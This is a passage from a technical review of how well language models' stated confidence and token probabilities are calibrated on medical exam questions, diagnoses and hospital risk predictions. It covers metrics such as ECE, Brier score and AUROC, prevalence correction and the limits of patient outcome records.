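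The large share of omissions is a problem for calibration scores in general, because answer confidence applies only to what the model wrote. A model can state 95% for a diagnosis, be right in 95% of such cases and still leave out the test that the patient needed. No weighting of its stated probabilities would detect the omission, because the missing test has no stated probability. An evaluator would have to ask the model for one, such as the probability that the plan omits something important.

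*IatroBench* (2026) also grades omissions, on a scale from 0 to 4. In one scenario about reducing harm in a risky situation, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five responses, while four of the five other models averaged 0.2 or less. In ten scenarios from the benchmark's "Golden Hour" category, GPT-5.2 never scored above 2. An average over all scenarios would hide this difference.

*Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic system for clinics with few resources. The system's ECE was 0.275, and its calibration was worst for the most critical conditions. The developer therefore had it show diagnoses in ranked order with a severity label, rather than show probabilities prominently. This seems sensible for a model with such large errors, but a doctor can't compare a rank with a decision threshold.

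### Misreadings of ECE

A model with an ECE of 0.10 need not make confidently wrong recommendations in "at least one in ten decisions", although Boie and colleagues write that it would. Four hypothetical models show this, each stating a single confidence level for all its answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers that are right | ECE | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with at least 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
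| 90% | 100% | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | 0.10 | 50% | 0% |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 10% | 10% |

The first model makes no errors, and its ECE comes entirely from underconfidence. The second is often wrong but never with high confidence. Only the third fits the description. The fourth makes as many confident errors as the third, but its ECE is zero.

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its error rate is at least as high as its ECE, because stated confidence can't exceed 100%. Boie and colleagues' results are consistent with this. GPT-5 was wrong on 8.9% of questions and had an ECE of 6.3%. But the inequality doesn't show how confident the model was when it was wrong. To find the rate of confident errors, an evaluator can count the wrong answers above a chosen confidence and divide by the total number of answers.

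The share of a model's errors that it makes with high confidence is also easy to misread. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports that the models stated high confidence in 88.4% of their worst errors. The share was 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 100% for Grok. A perfectly calibrated model could have a similar result. If it states 95% confidence in 1,000 answers and 50% in 20 others, it makes 50 errors in the first group and 10 in the second, so 83% of its errors come with high confidence. Confidence in that study also had almost no correlation with accuracy, at most 0.124 for any model, which is better evidence of a problem.

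A low ECE limits the harm from trusting a model's probabilities, but only loosely when the harm is severe and rare. Since calibration decision loss is at most twice the exact ECE, an ECE of 0.02 means that trusting the model adds a loss of at most 0.04 per patient, on a scale where a missed emergency counts as 1. For 1,000 patients, that limit equals 40 missed emergencies. Model X's added loss, equivalent to 108 needless referrals or about 11 missed emergencies, is well within it. Lowering the limit to one missed emergency per 1,000 patients would require an ECE of 0.0005. Even if a model correctly stated 5% for 1,000 patients, chance alone would produce a gap about ten times that large between the stated and observed rates.

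### Why calibration is still useful

The main argument for calibration is that people can use the same probability even when mistakes have different consequences for them. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a rain forecast, which one person uses to decide whether to take an umbrella and another uses to decide whether to hold a party outdoors. The two decisions have different thresholds, but the forecaster doesn't need to know either.

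If a forecast is perfectly calibrated, taking it at face value is the best way to use it for every possible decision. Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that only calibrated forecasts have this property.

In the kidney stone example, the same 10% probability justified going to hospital at one cost ratio and staying at home at another. A model that only told people to go or stay would have to apply one cost ratio to everyone.

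Errors like model Y's can matter too. Stating 80% instead of 90% does no harm when the threshold is 9%, but it would mislead a doctor considering a treatment so dangerous that it is worth giving only when the probability of disease is above 85%. A developer who doesn't know what people will use the model for can't tell in advance which errors are harmless.

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for recent releases in nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All the reports included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration.

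## Tests on medical exam questions and diagnostic cases

Developers publish little about calibration, so most of the evidence on medical answers comes from outside researchers. They usually give a model multiple-choice exam questions, ask it to choose an option and state its confidence from 0 to 100, and check the choice against the answer key. They then divide the confidence by 100 and compute ECE, the Brier score or AUROC.

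This design is cheap and needs no patients, but it leaves out much of what makes medical decisions hard. An exam question has one right answer, which is always among the options, whereas a patient may have two illnesses or one that nobody has thought of. Examiners also choose how often each disease comes up, so a rare tumour may appear as often as a common infection. A model that is right on about 90% of the questions for which it states 90% confidence may therefore do better or worse among real patients. Every mistake also loses the same mark, although some mistakes would harm patients more than others. The tests therefore measure answer confidence on the examiners' mix of cases, and nobody can use the results to set a decision threshold for a patient.

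### Six models in twenty specialties

Boie and colleagues drew their 100 questions per specialty from MedMCQA, a public collection of more than 194,000 questions in the style of undergraduate medical exams. Each of six models explained and chose an answer, then gave a confidence rating in response to a second prompt that repeated the question and answer. Accuracy and ECE are averages over the 20 specialties.

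| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if it had always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

The last column is each model's error rate, which is also the ECE it would have had if it had claimed certainty every time. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model, but its ECE was barely below its error rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ECE was about half its error rate.

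Boie and colleagues conclude from the three GPT-5 models that larger models may assess themselves better. The table only weakly supports this. GPT-5-nano's error rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than GPT-5's, but its ECE was only 2.9 points higher, so it probably stated lower confidence as well. Its ECE was 40% lower than it would have been if the model had always stated complete certainty, compared with 29% lower for GPT-5.

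The samples are small for estimating expected calibration error (ECE). With 100 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model as accurate as GPT-5 would have an ECE of roughly 0.02 to 0.04 by chance, depending on how widely it spread its answers over the bins. The difference of 0.003 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is well within the variation between specialties. The difference of 0.064 between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is about four times its standard error, so it is probably real.

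The comparison between specialties is less reliable. Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Those were also the specialties with the highest and lowest accuracy, and a model that is nearly always confident will look worse calibrated wherever it makes more mistakes. All six models answered the same questions, so averaging over models doesn't remove chance differences in which questions were sampled, and comparing only the highest and lowest of 20 specialties exaggerates those differences. Errors in the answer key could also raise a specialty's ECE, since they would make every model look overconfident at once. Boie and colleagues mention ambiguous answers and question difficulty as possible causes but did not test either.

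The wording of the prompt is another weakness. The model had to "rate the uncertainty of the proposed answer" on a scale from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain"). A model that rated its uncertainty and ignored the scale's labels would give a low number when it was confident. If GPT-5 had done this for one answer in 20, stating 5% for answers that were nearly all right, the error alone could have added about 0.04 to its ECE. The lower end of the scale also isn't a probability. A model that can only guess at a four-choice question should state 25%, but the label "definitely uncertain" may lead it to state 0.

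In the ConfidenceBench prompt, ffrench-Constant and colleagues avoid both problems by asking for the probability that the answer is correct and explaining that 50 means a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options.

### How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

A doctor who wants to know which answers to check needs the model to be less confident when it is wrong. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* tested this on 12 older models with 655 licensing exam questions, each in three wordings. According to its abstract, mean confidence differed between right and wrong answers by only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points. But in the full results, Llama-3-70B had a difference of 5.9 points, and four models, including GPT-3.5, were more confident on average when they were wrong.

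The difference between a model's average confidence on right and wrong answers is hard to interpret without the spread. If a model stated 95% for every right answer and 90% for every wrong one, a difference of five points would be enough to rank every right answer above every wrong one. The actual spread was much wider. Assuming normal distributions with the published standard deviations, GPT-4o's difference of 5.4 points corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60. Llama-3-70B's larger difference corresponds to only 0.57, because its confidence varied more from question to question.

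In the same results, GPT-4o was unexpectedly underconfident. It stated 63% confidence on average and was right 74% of the time. This is probably because the prompt asked for percentages for all four options that added up to 100%, so a model could state 95% for one option only by leaving 5% for the other three. In another study, which asked for a single number, GPT-4o's confidence was typically above 80%. The two studies also used different questions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the format, but it is a reason not to treat overconfidence as a fixed property of a model.

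*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in 2024 on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. It compared the confidence each model wrote with the token probability of the letter it chose. Token probability suits one-letter answers well because the probability isn't split among different wordings of the same answer.

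Token probability ranked the answers better than stated confidence did for all nine models. Its AUROC was 0.87 for GPT-4o, against 0.70 for stated confidence. For Llama 3.1 70B the figures were 0.84 and 0.58, and for Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model, 0.71 and 0.51. GPT-4o got roughly 280 questions wrong. With each signal at the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using stated confidence would have meant accepting about 70 of these errors. Using token probability would have reduced that to about 35 and kept more of the right answers. Both cut-offs were chosen on the same questions used to test them, which makes both signals look better than they are.

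The token values were not much better as probabilities, however. They also clustered near 100%, and GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.09 with token probability and 0.10 with stated confidence. By this measure, its stated confidence was no better than giving 89%, its overall accuracy, for every answer, which would also have scored about 0.10. The AUROC shows that stated confidence still contained some information, and recalibration could probably recover part of it.

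Token probability has two drawbacks outside exams. Many companies don't provide it, which is why Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini. It is also harder to interpret for a diagnosis of several words. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, give the example of a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a reaction to certain drugs. The model gave a low probability to the first fragment, "Ant", but the fragments after it were almost certain. The average over the whole phrase was therefore 0.754, which hid the low probability at the start.

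Stated confidence can also be unreliable when the answers are free text. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, models answered simulated patients' questions about 200 radiology reports and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. They answered 98% of questions about terminology accurately and completely, but only 82% of those about diagnostic confidence, and they were highly confident in most of their worst errors. A rating of 8 out of 10 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of being right, so these results are better evidence that the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones poorly than that they are miscalibrated by a particular amount.

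### Agreement among repeated answers

If token probabilities aren't available, a hospital can still measure how often a model's repeated answers agree. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this on 94 quiz cases with images in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*. Each of four models answered every case 20 times and stated its confidence each time.

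They also tested a combined score. For each option, they multiplied its share of the 20 answers by its average stated confidence, and they used the highest result as the score. If 12 of the 20 answers were option A, with an average confidence of 80%, the result for option A would be 0.6 × 80% = 48%. The table shows the AUROC of each signal.

| Model | Confidence stated with the first answer | Share of answers that agree | Combined score |
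|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Han and colleagues favour the combined score because it was the only signal that did significantly better than chance for all four models. The evidence for it is strong only for Gemini 3 Pro, whose first stated confidence was almost useless. For GPT-5, the gain over asking once was 0.05, and the 95% intervals extend about 0.1 on either side of each value. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, asking once had the highest AUROC. The comparison is also not exactly like for like, since stated confidence was scored against the first answer and agreement against the most common one. The combined score needs twenty calls per case, which is a lot for such an uncertain gain.

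A larger comparison gives more support to agreement among repeated answers as a measure of confidence. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties. They measured agreement with semantic entropy, which groups repeated answers by meaning and calculates how evenly they are spread across the groups. If all ten answers choose the same option, the entropy is zero and the model counts as fully confident. Semantic entropy had the best overall combination of calibration and AUROC, as agreement among samples had in earlier medical work on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Stated confidence was more reliable in larger models, but semantic entropy worked well even in most of the small ones.

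No model was best on every measure. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest, was right on only about half the questions in most common specialties and was among the worst calibrated, but its semantic entropy distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any other model's. DeepSeek-R1-70B had the highest accuracy in paediatrics, at about 89%, but was less well calibrated there than Llama-3.1-70B, which had about 85%. These comparisons between specialties all use semantic entropy, so they don't show whether the models' stated confidence would vary in the same way.

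All ten models scored between 27% and 35% in speech and language pathology, close to the 25% expected from guessing, although the best of them reached about 90% in several other fields. The models may lack the knowledge, or the questions or answer key may be faulty. Such faults would make any confident model look badly calibrated.

Testoni and Calixto also looked for a signal that takes less computation, using the reasoning that some models write before they answer. They counted the words and word fragments, the questions the model asked itself and the occurrences of "Wait", and fitted a regression that predicts from these counts whether the answer is right. This method needs only one answer per question. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, it had an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.84 for semantic entropy and 0.66 for average token probability. Its ECE was only 0.014, partly because the regression, unlike the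 other signals, was fitted to answers already marked right or wrong, which amounts to recalibration.

### Diagnoses from incomplete information

Exam questions normally contain all the facts needed for the answer, but in a consultation the facts arrive gradually, and a model may have to give a confidence estimate after the first complaint. Ren and colleagues imitated this by showing two models, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1, first 1% of each case, then 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The cases were 402 dialogues between doctors and patients, some of them synthetic, and 181 exam cases without the answer options. The models gave a diagnosis at each stage, and the researchers compared 27 ways of measuring confidence.

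Accuracy rose steadily as the models saw more of the case, and stated confidence usually rose with it. For GPT-4.1, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy over the six stages was at least 0.98 on all three sets of cases. But a model can be badly overconfident at every stage even when this correlation is perfect, as it would be if accuracy rose from 10% to 60% while confidence rose in step from 85% to 95%. Ren and colleagues don't report calibration error, so their results don't show whether confidence rose enough to match accuracy.

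They also measured AUROC, and the best signal depended on the kind of case. On the dialogues, stated confidence did better than token probability and agreement, but it did poorly on the exam cases, where agreement did best. Agreement may therefore not be the best signal in conversations with patients, even if it is on exam questions.

Ren and colleagues suggest why agreement among a model's repeated answers can mislead in medicine. A patient who reports only a fever might have influenza, a cold or pneumonia. A model that has seen far more text about influenza may answer "flu" every time, and the agreement then reflects the word's frequency in the training data more than the evidence about the patient.

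Some researchers argue that medical confidence should measure whether the information is complete as well as whether the diagnosis is right. If a patient mentions only stomach pain and fever, and the model correctly guesses food poisoning, they think it shouldn't be highly confident, because appendicitis would fit too. That seems right, but ordinary calibration already covers it. If food poisoning is the cause in 40% of patients with the same two complaints, a calibrated model that knows nothing more should state 40%, even when its diagnosis is right. Testing for this requires many cases at each level of information, which ordinary exam sets don't provide.

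In the study's own method, MedConf, the model proposes a diagnosis, retrieves medical texts about it and lists the symptoms that a patient with that illness should have. It then checks whether what the patient has said supports, contradicts or leaves out each symptom, and bases its confidence on the results. With Llama-3.1 on one set of dialogues, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods. That average includes some very weak methods, so MedConf's advantage over the best of the 27 is smaller.

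### Newer models and the habit of high confidence

More reasoning before the answer seems to help, up to a point. In the ConfidenceBench tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, far better than the 0.182 it would have scored by giving its overall accuracy, 76%, as its confidence in every answer. Newer models do not always score better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than any of the older models.

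ConfidenceBench isn't a medical test, and its questions may make good calibration easier. A quarter of them ask for facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model only has to recognise this kind of question to give the right confidence, about 25%. Medical exam questions offer fewer such clues. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the best models.

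Models that reason at length can still be strongly biased towards stating high confidence. Wang and colleagues found this bias in three small open reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B. The models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers to mathematics problems, and they stated the same few high values for wrong answers as for right ones. Even after calibration training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

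This happens because, in this kind of training, the model learns only from the confidence values it states. If it almost never states 30%, it is almost never rewarded for doing so when 30% would have been right, so the training has little effect on how often it states that value.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a step before the reward training. They had the model attempt each problem 50 times and gave every attempt a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate and the result of that attempt (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solved a problem in 40% of attempts, a right answer got a target of 70% and a wrong one 20%. They then trained the model on equal numbers of examples for each target, so that low values appeared as often as high ones. With this step, ECE after reward training fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions.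 AUROC rose by about 0.04 and 0.02 respectively. The models were small and none of the questions were medical, but the method should apply wherever a model rarely states low confidence.

Some frontier models already state lower confidence when they should. In Ibrahim and Zaki's text-labelling study, 19 language models stated their confidence in labels such as a text's emotion or political ideology. Ibrahim and Zaki compared these models with Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text and whose developer trains it specifically for calibration. The table gives the median over 15 tasks.

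| Model | ECE | Share of labels with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy of those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 10% | 94% |
| Jev | 0.157 | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |

The three Claude models had less than half of Jev's calibration error, although their confidence was only a number written in the answer. This contradicts the general rule, based on models from 2023 and 2024, that stated confidence is too inflated to use. The Claude models gave high confidence to only a small share of the labels, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to three quarters of them. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best median score for the labels themselves.

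The ranking is open to dispute. With equal-count bins, Sonnet 5 fell slightly behind Jev, while Opus 5 stayed ahead with every binning method. The OpenAI and Google models ran at low reasoning effort, which may have hurt their calibration, as it did for GPT-5 in ConfidenceBench. The labels are also judgements on which trained people disagree, so a confident answer that differs from the official label isn't always a mistake.

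A model with a good median calibration error can still be badly calibrated on some tasks. Jev's calibration error was 0.063 on recognising features of Indian English, where Ibrahim and Zaki had expected it to do badly, but 0.538 on judging empathy in conversations between people offering each other support. Jev gave at least 90% confidence to 78% of its empathy labels, and 38% of them were right. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking a model's confidence on a small set of marked examples for each new task before relying on any cut-off. A hospital would need marked cases from each specialty in which it plans to use the model.

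## Tests against patient outcomes and population records

A model that is well calibrated on exam questions can be badly calibrated on patients. *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model of the same name, which works like Jev but is adapted to medicine. The model returns token probabilities instead of writing a number. Its ECE was between 0.028 and 0.063 on three of four sets of exam questions and written cases, but 0.286 when it estimated the risk that hospital patients would die before discharge. Those estimates averaged 31%, while 2.6% of the patients died.

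Answering exam questions and predicting patient deaths require different kinds of probability. A model that knows enough medicine can be certain of an exam answer, but nobody can be certain on a patient's first day in hospital whether that patient will die. Even the best possible model therefore has to give most patients a probability between 0% and 100%.

### How a record becomes a test

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, developed a method for such tests using US census records. A program turns each person's record into a prompt that names the population (US residents surveyed in 2018), describes the person by ten characteristics such as age and sex, and asks for the probability that the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The recorded income supplies the outcome. People with the same ten characteristics earn different amounts, so the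 outcome is inherently uncertain, as it is in a medical prognosis.

The prompt has to name the population because people who fit the same description can have different incomes in different places or years. No single set of probabilities could be calibrated for every population.

Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models on data from 160,000 people. They compared the token probabilities of the two answer letters with a probability that the model wrote as a number. When GPT-4o mini estimated whether people earned more than $50,000, its token probabilities had an ECE of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.85, and its stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.83. About 37% of the people earned more than $50,000, so stating 37% for everyone would have given a Brier score of 0.23. The token probabilities ranked people well but had a slightly worse Brier score of 0.24. The stated probabilities scored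 0.16.

Most of the other chat models also had a lower ECE with stated probabilities, though sometimes only slightly. Llama 3 70B's ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.25, and Yi 34B's rose. A conventional boosted decision tree model trained on 1.5 million census records had an AUROC of 0.90 and an ECE close to zero.

Errors also differed between groups. The chat versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B had the largest differences. On average, they gave Black people probabilities 17 and 13 percentage points lower, respectively, than they gave Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. A lender who applied one cut-off to these estimates would turn away more Black applicants than equally well-off Asian applicants. Some models without chat training erred in the opposite direction.

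### Early tests on diagnoses

*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on five written cases that 553 clinicians had assessed in an earlier survey. The study compared both sets of estimates with reference probabilities from research, not with patients' actual outcomes. In the pneumonia case, the reference probability before any test was 25% to 42%. GPT-4's median estimate was 72%, and the clinicians' was 80%.

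GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians before testing and after a negative test result. After a positive result, it was more accurate in two cases, about equal in two and less accurate in one. Some of its advantage came from giving 100 answers to each case that varied less than those of the 553 clinicians. In a case of harmless bacteria in the urine, the actual probability of infection before testing was at most 1%. GPT-4's median estimate was further off than the clinicians' (26% against 20%), but its average error was smaller because many clinicians gave much higher estimates.

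*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B on data from 660 hospital patients. The models were given each patient's vital signs and laboratory results as text and asked about three diagnoses. Physicians had established the correct diagnoses by reading the patients' charts. The AUROC averaged 0.51 for stated probabilities and 0.50 for token probabilities, so neither was better than chance. Boosted trees trained on the same data did better on all three diagnoses.

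Mistral's token probabilities were all between 32.3% and 33.7%, whichever disease the question named. Sepsis was present in 43% of patients, an irregular heartbeat in 16% and heart failure in 11%. The calibration errors for the three were 0.07, 0.18 and 0.21, roughly the distance from one third to each prevalence. The token probabilities therefore contained almost no information about the patient or how common the disease was.

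Stated probabilities were sensitive to the prompt. When Gao and colleagues added the patient's sex to the prompt, Llama 3 70B's ECE for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01. The model may have given nearly every patient a probability of about 11%, so the lower ECE does not necessarily mean it had learned to recognise heart failure.

### Newer models on hospital records

Larger language models rank patients better than chance, but conventional models trained on local records usually rank them more accurately. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a yes-or-no prediction and the likelihood that it was correct, for 1,500 patients from each of two hospitals. GPT-4's AUROC was 0.63 for discharge within 24 hours, compared with 0.85 for boosted trees, and 0.60 for transfer to intensive care, compared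 with 0.89.

When predicting intensive care admission, GPT-3.5 had a much better Brier score than GPT-4 (0.060 against 0.219), although GPT-3.5's AUROC was only 0.52. This is probably because few patients went to intensive care and GPT-3.5 nearly always gave a low risk.

Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, tested the risks stated by GPT-5.1 on two public collections of intensive care records. One test used the risk of death in hospital, and the other used the risk of sepsis starting within six hours. The table compares these results with those from the census test of GPT-4o mini. The last column gives the Brier score for stating the prevalence in every case.

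| Outcome and prevalence | Model | ECE | AUROC | AUROC of best conventional model | Brier score | Brier score of constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (37%) | GPT-4o mini | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Death in hospital (14%) | GPT-5.1 | 0.085 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.103 | 0.122 |
| Sepsis within six hours (4%) | GPT-5.1 | 0.161 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.084 | 0.039 |

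GPT-5.1's estimates of the risk of death were useful without adjustment, but its estimates of sepsis risk had more than twice the squared error of predicting 4% for every patient. The prevalence of sepsis was 4% and the ECE was 0.161, so the stated risks must have averaged between about 12% and 20%, three to five times the actual rate.

The newest systems also tend to rank patients by risk less accurately than specialised models do. In *ViSTA*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol predict acute kidney injury from data on patients' first 24 hours in intensive care. Its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.81 for the best of six specialised models. MedJev is an exception, with an AUROC of 0.926 for death in hospital, compared with 0.902 for boosted trees trained on up to 1,000 local cases, though that difference could be due to chance.

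Whether stated or token probabilities work better depends partly on whether the model reasons first. Jang and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 3,228 patients. When it reasoned before answering, its token probability for one of the two outcomes was at least 99.98% for every patient. Its reasoning often ended with a sentence such as "this patient is likely to die", after which the next word was almost certain. Jang and colleagues therefore used stated probabilities to test reasoning models. Without reasoning, token probabilities had the advantage of being finer-grained, since seven numbers accounted for 75% of the risks that gpt-oss-120b stated.

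They also trained a small model on recorded outcomes to write the evidence for survival and for death separately, then give the outcome without a verdict in between. Its token probabilities had an average ECE of 0.038 across five datasets. On sepsis its ECE was 0.039, but stating 0% for everyone would have given 0.040. Its Brier score of 0.035, compared with 0.039 for that constant forecast, is better evidence for the model.

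*CURA* (2026) notes that most studies of risk prediction with clinical language models focus on discrimination. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studied deaths after brain haemorrhage and found that the models' outputs varied substantially with the wording of the prompt. It advises caution in reading the models' numbers as risks.

### Moving a probability to another population

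Much of the error in these tests could come from differences in prevalence. A probability that is accurate in one population is too high in another where the disease is rarer, even if the disease looks the same in both.

Suppose half of the 1,000 patients in a test sample are ill, and a calibrated model states an 80% probability of illness for 100 of the 1,000. Of these 100, 80 are ill and 20 are well, so the model states 80% for 16% of ill patients and 4% of well ones. Now suppose 10,000 people use the model and 2% of them are ill. If the model still states 80% for 16% of ill people and 4% of well people, it does so for 32 of the 200 who are ill and 392 of the 9,800 who are well. Only 32 of these 424 people, or about 7.5%, are ill.

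In odds, the same correction is

new odds = stated odds × (odds of illness in the new population / odds of illness in the old one).

A stated probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4. The correction changes these odds to 4 × (0.0204/1) = 0.082, which is a probability of 7.5%. Flores and colleagues use it in their adjusted log score.

At the threshold of 1/11 from the earlier examples, the correction reverses the decision. Referring all 424 people would result in 392 needless referrals. Keeping them at home would miss 32 cases, which count as much as 320 needless referrals. A patient with a stated probability of 80% should therefore stay at home, and only a stated probability above about 83% would justify referral.

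The correction may not suit a language model, because the formula needs the prevalence at which the stated probabilities are right. For a conventional risk model, this is normally the prevalence in its training data. A language model was trained on textbooks, case reports and exam questions as well as ordinary conversation, and nobody knows what prevalence its probabilities correspond to. That prevalence may differ between diseases or between wordings of the prompt.

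MedJev's average estimate of the risk of death was 31% in a group of patients of whom few died. If its estimates were calibrated for some other population, the death rate there would have to be higher than 31%, because a larger share of those patients would be ones MedJev rates as high-risk. Few hospitals have such a population. MedJev's estimates are probably not calibrated for any real one, in which case adjusting for prevalence alone can't correct them.

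A user could instead put the prevalence in the prompt. GPT-4 could already do the arithmetic in 2023. On a purely statistical question in the test by Rodman and colleagues, it gave the correct answer of 2%, while the clinicians' median answer was 95%. Combining a prevalence with a patient's whole record is harder, and a model might give the prevalence too much or too little weight. The user might also correct twice. If the model has already allowed for a prevalence of 2% and states 7.5%, applying the formula would lower that to 0.17%, and a patient close to the threshold would seem to be in almost no danger.

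The formula also assumes, like the adjusted log score, that only the prevalence differs between populations. Flores and colleagues consider this reasonable when a disease that is already present causes the symptoms. They distinguish such cases from those where the patient's characteristics lead to a later event, which often call for other methods, such as survival analysis. Death in hospital seems closer to the second kind. If one hospital treats heart attacks better than another, patients who arrive in the same condition can die less often there, and its survivors will include people who would have died at the other hospital.

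Recalibration on local cases avoids the need to know the model's assumed prevalence. Lee and colleagues fitted two numbers, a and b, in

corrected log odds = a × (stated log odds) + b.

The prevalence correction is the special case in which a is 1. Letting a vary also corrects estimates that are too extreme or not extreme enough. MedJev's ECE for death fell from 0.286 to about 0.03 with 50 local cases and to 0.007 in the main test, with no change in AUROC.

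Fifty cases are probably too few for a rare outcome. At a death rate of 2.6%, a random sample of 50 contains no deaths about a quarter of the time. An ECE of 0.03 is also no better than the 0.026 a model would get by stating 0% for everyone. A hospital should therefore count the deaths in its sample as well as the patients, and check the result with net benefit at the threshold it uses.

### What records cannot settle

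Recorded outcomes depend on treatment. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of death, which is their actual risk without intensive treatment. Their doctors recognise the danger without the model and treat all of them intensively, and 10 die. The model appears to overestimate the risk by 30 percentage points, and recalibrating it on these outcomes would lower its 40% to 10%. A doctor who then relied on the 10% might withhold the treatment that had kept the risk low.

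A decision about treatment depends on the risk with and without it, but a patient's record contains the outcome of only the option chosen. The man with a pain in his side needs to know his risk if he stays at home, but hospital records describe people who came to hospital. A prompt could at least specify which risk to estimate, for example "if the patient receives no treatment", though the records would still not show whether the answer was right. Randomised trials can provide that evidence, and so can comparisons of similar treated and untreated patients if doctors' reasons for treating are known.

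Some outcomes are decisions by staff. The tests by Brown and colleagues used discharge and transfer to intensive care, which depend on free beds and local habits as well as on illness. This may be partly why locally trained models did so much better. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that boosted trees clearly outperformed MedJev at predicting admission from the emergency department but not at predicting death. A model that predicts admissions perfectly would reproduce the hospital's mistakes about whom to admit.

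Other outcomes are never recorded. The kidney injury test in *ViSTA* included only patients who stayed in intensive care for at least 48 hours and had a follow-up blood test. Patients who recovered quickly or died early had no recorded outcome, so the measured prevalence of 20.5% may not apply to everyone in intensive care at 24 hours. In-hospital mortality figures also omit deaths after discharge, and readmission figures may omit patients who return to a different hospital.

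Missing outcomes can make it impossible to tell whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk. Suppose a model states a 10% risk of an emergency for each of 1,000 people it advises to stay at home. Hospital records show 60 emergencies, and 100 people can't be traced. The actual rate could be anywhere from 6% to 16%, so the stated 10% could be too high or too low. Collecting more records would not narrow that range if the same share of outcomes were missing.

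Public datasets may also have been in a model's training data. The two collections on which Jang and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 come from open competitions held in 2012 and 2019. They did not test it on three other databases because the terms of use forbid sending those records to outside language model services. The records that are easiest to use with commercial models are therefore also the most likely to have been in their training data. A protected cloud service, like the one Brown and colleagues used for GPT-4, can help. GPT-5.1 probably had not memorised the outcomes on a large scale, because it ranked patients less well than the specialised models did.

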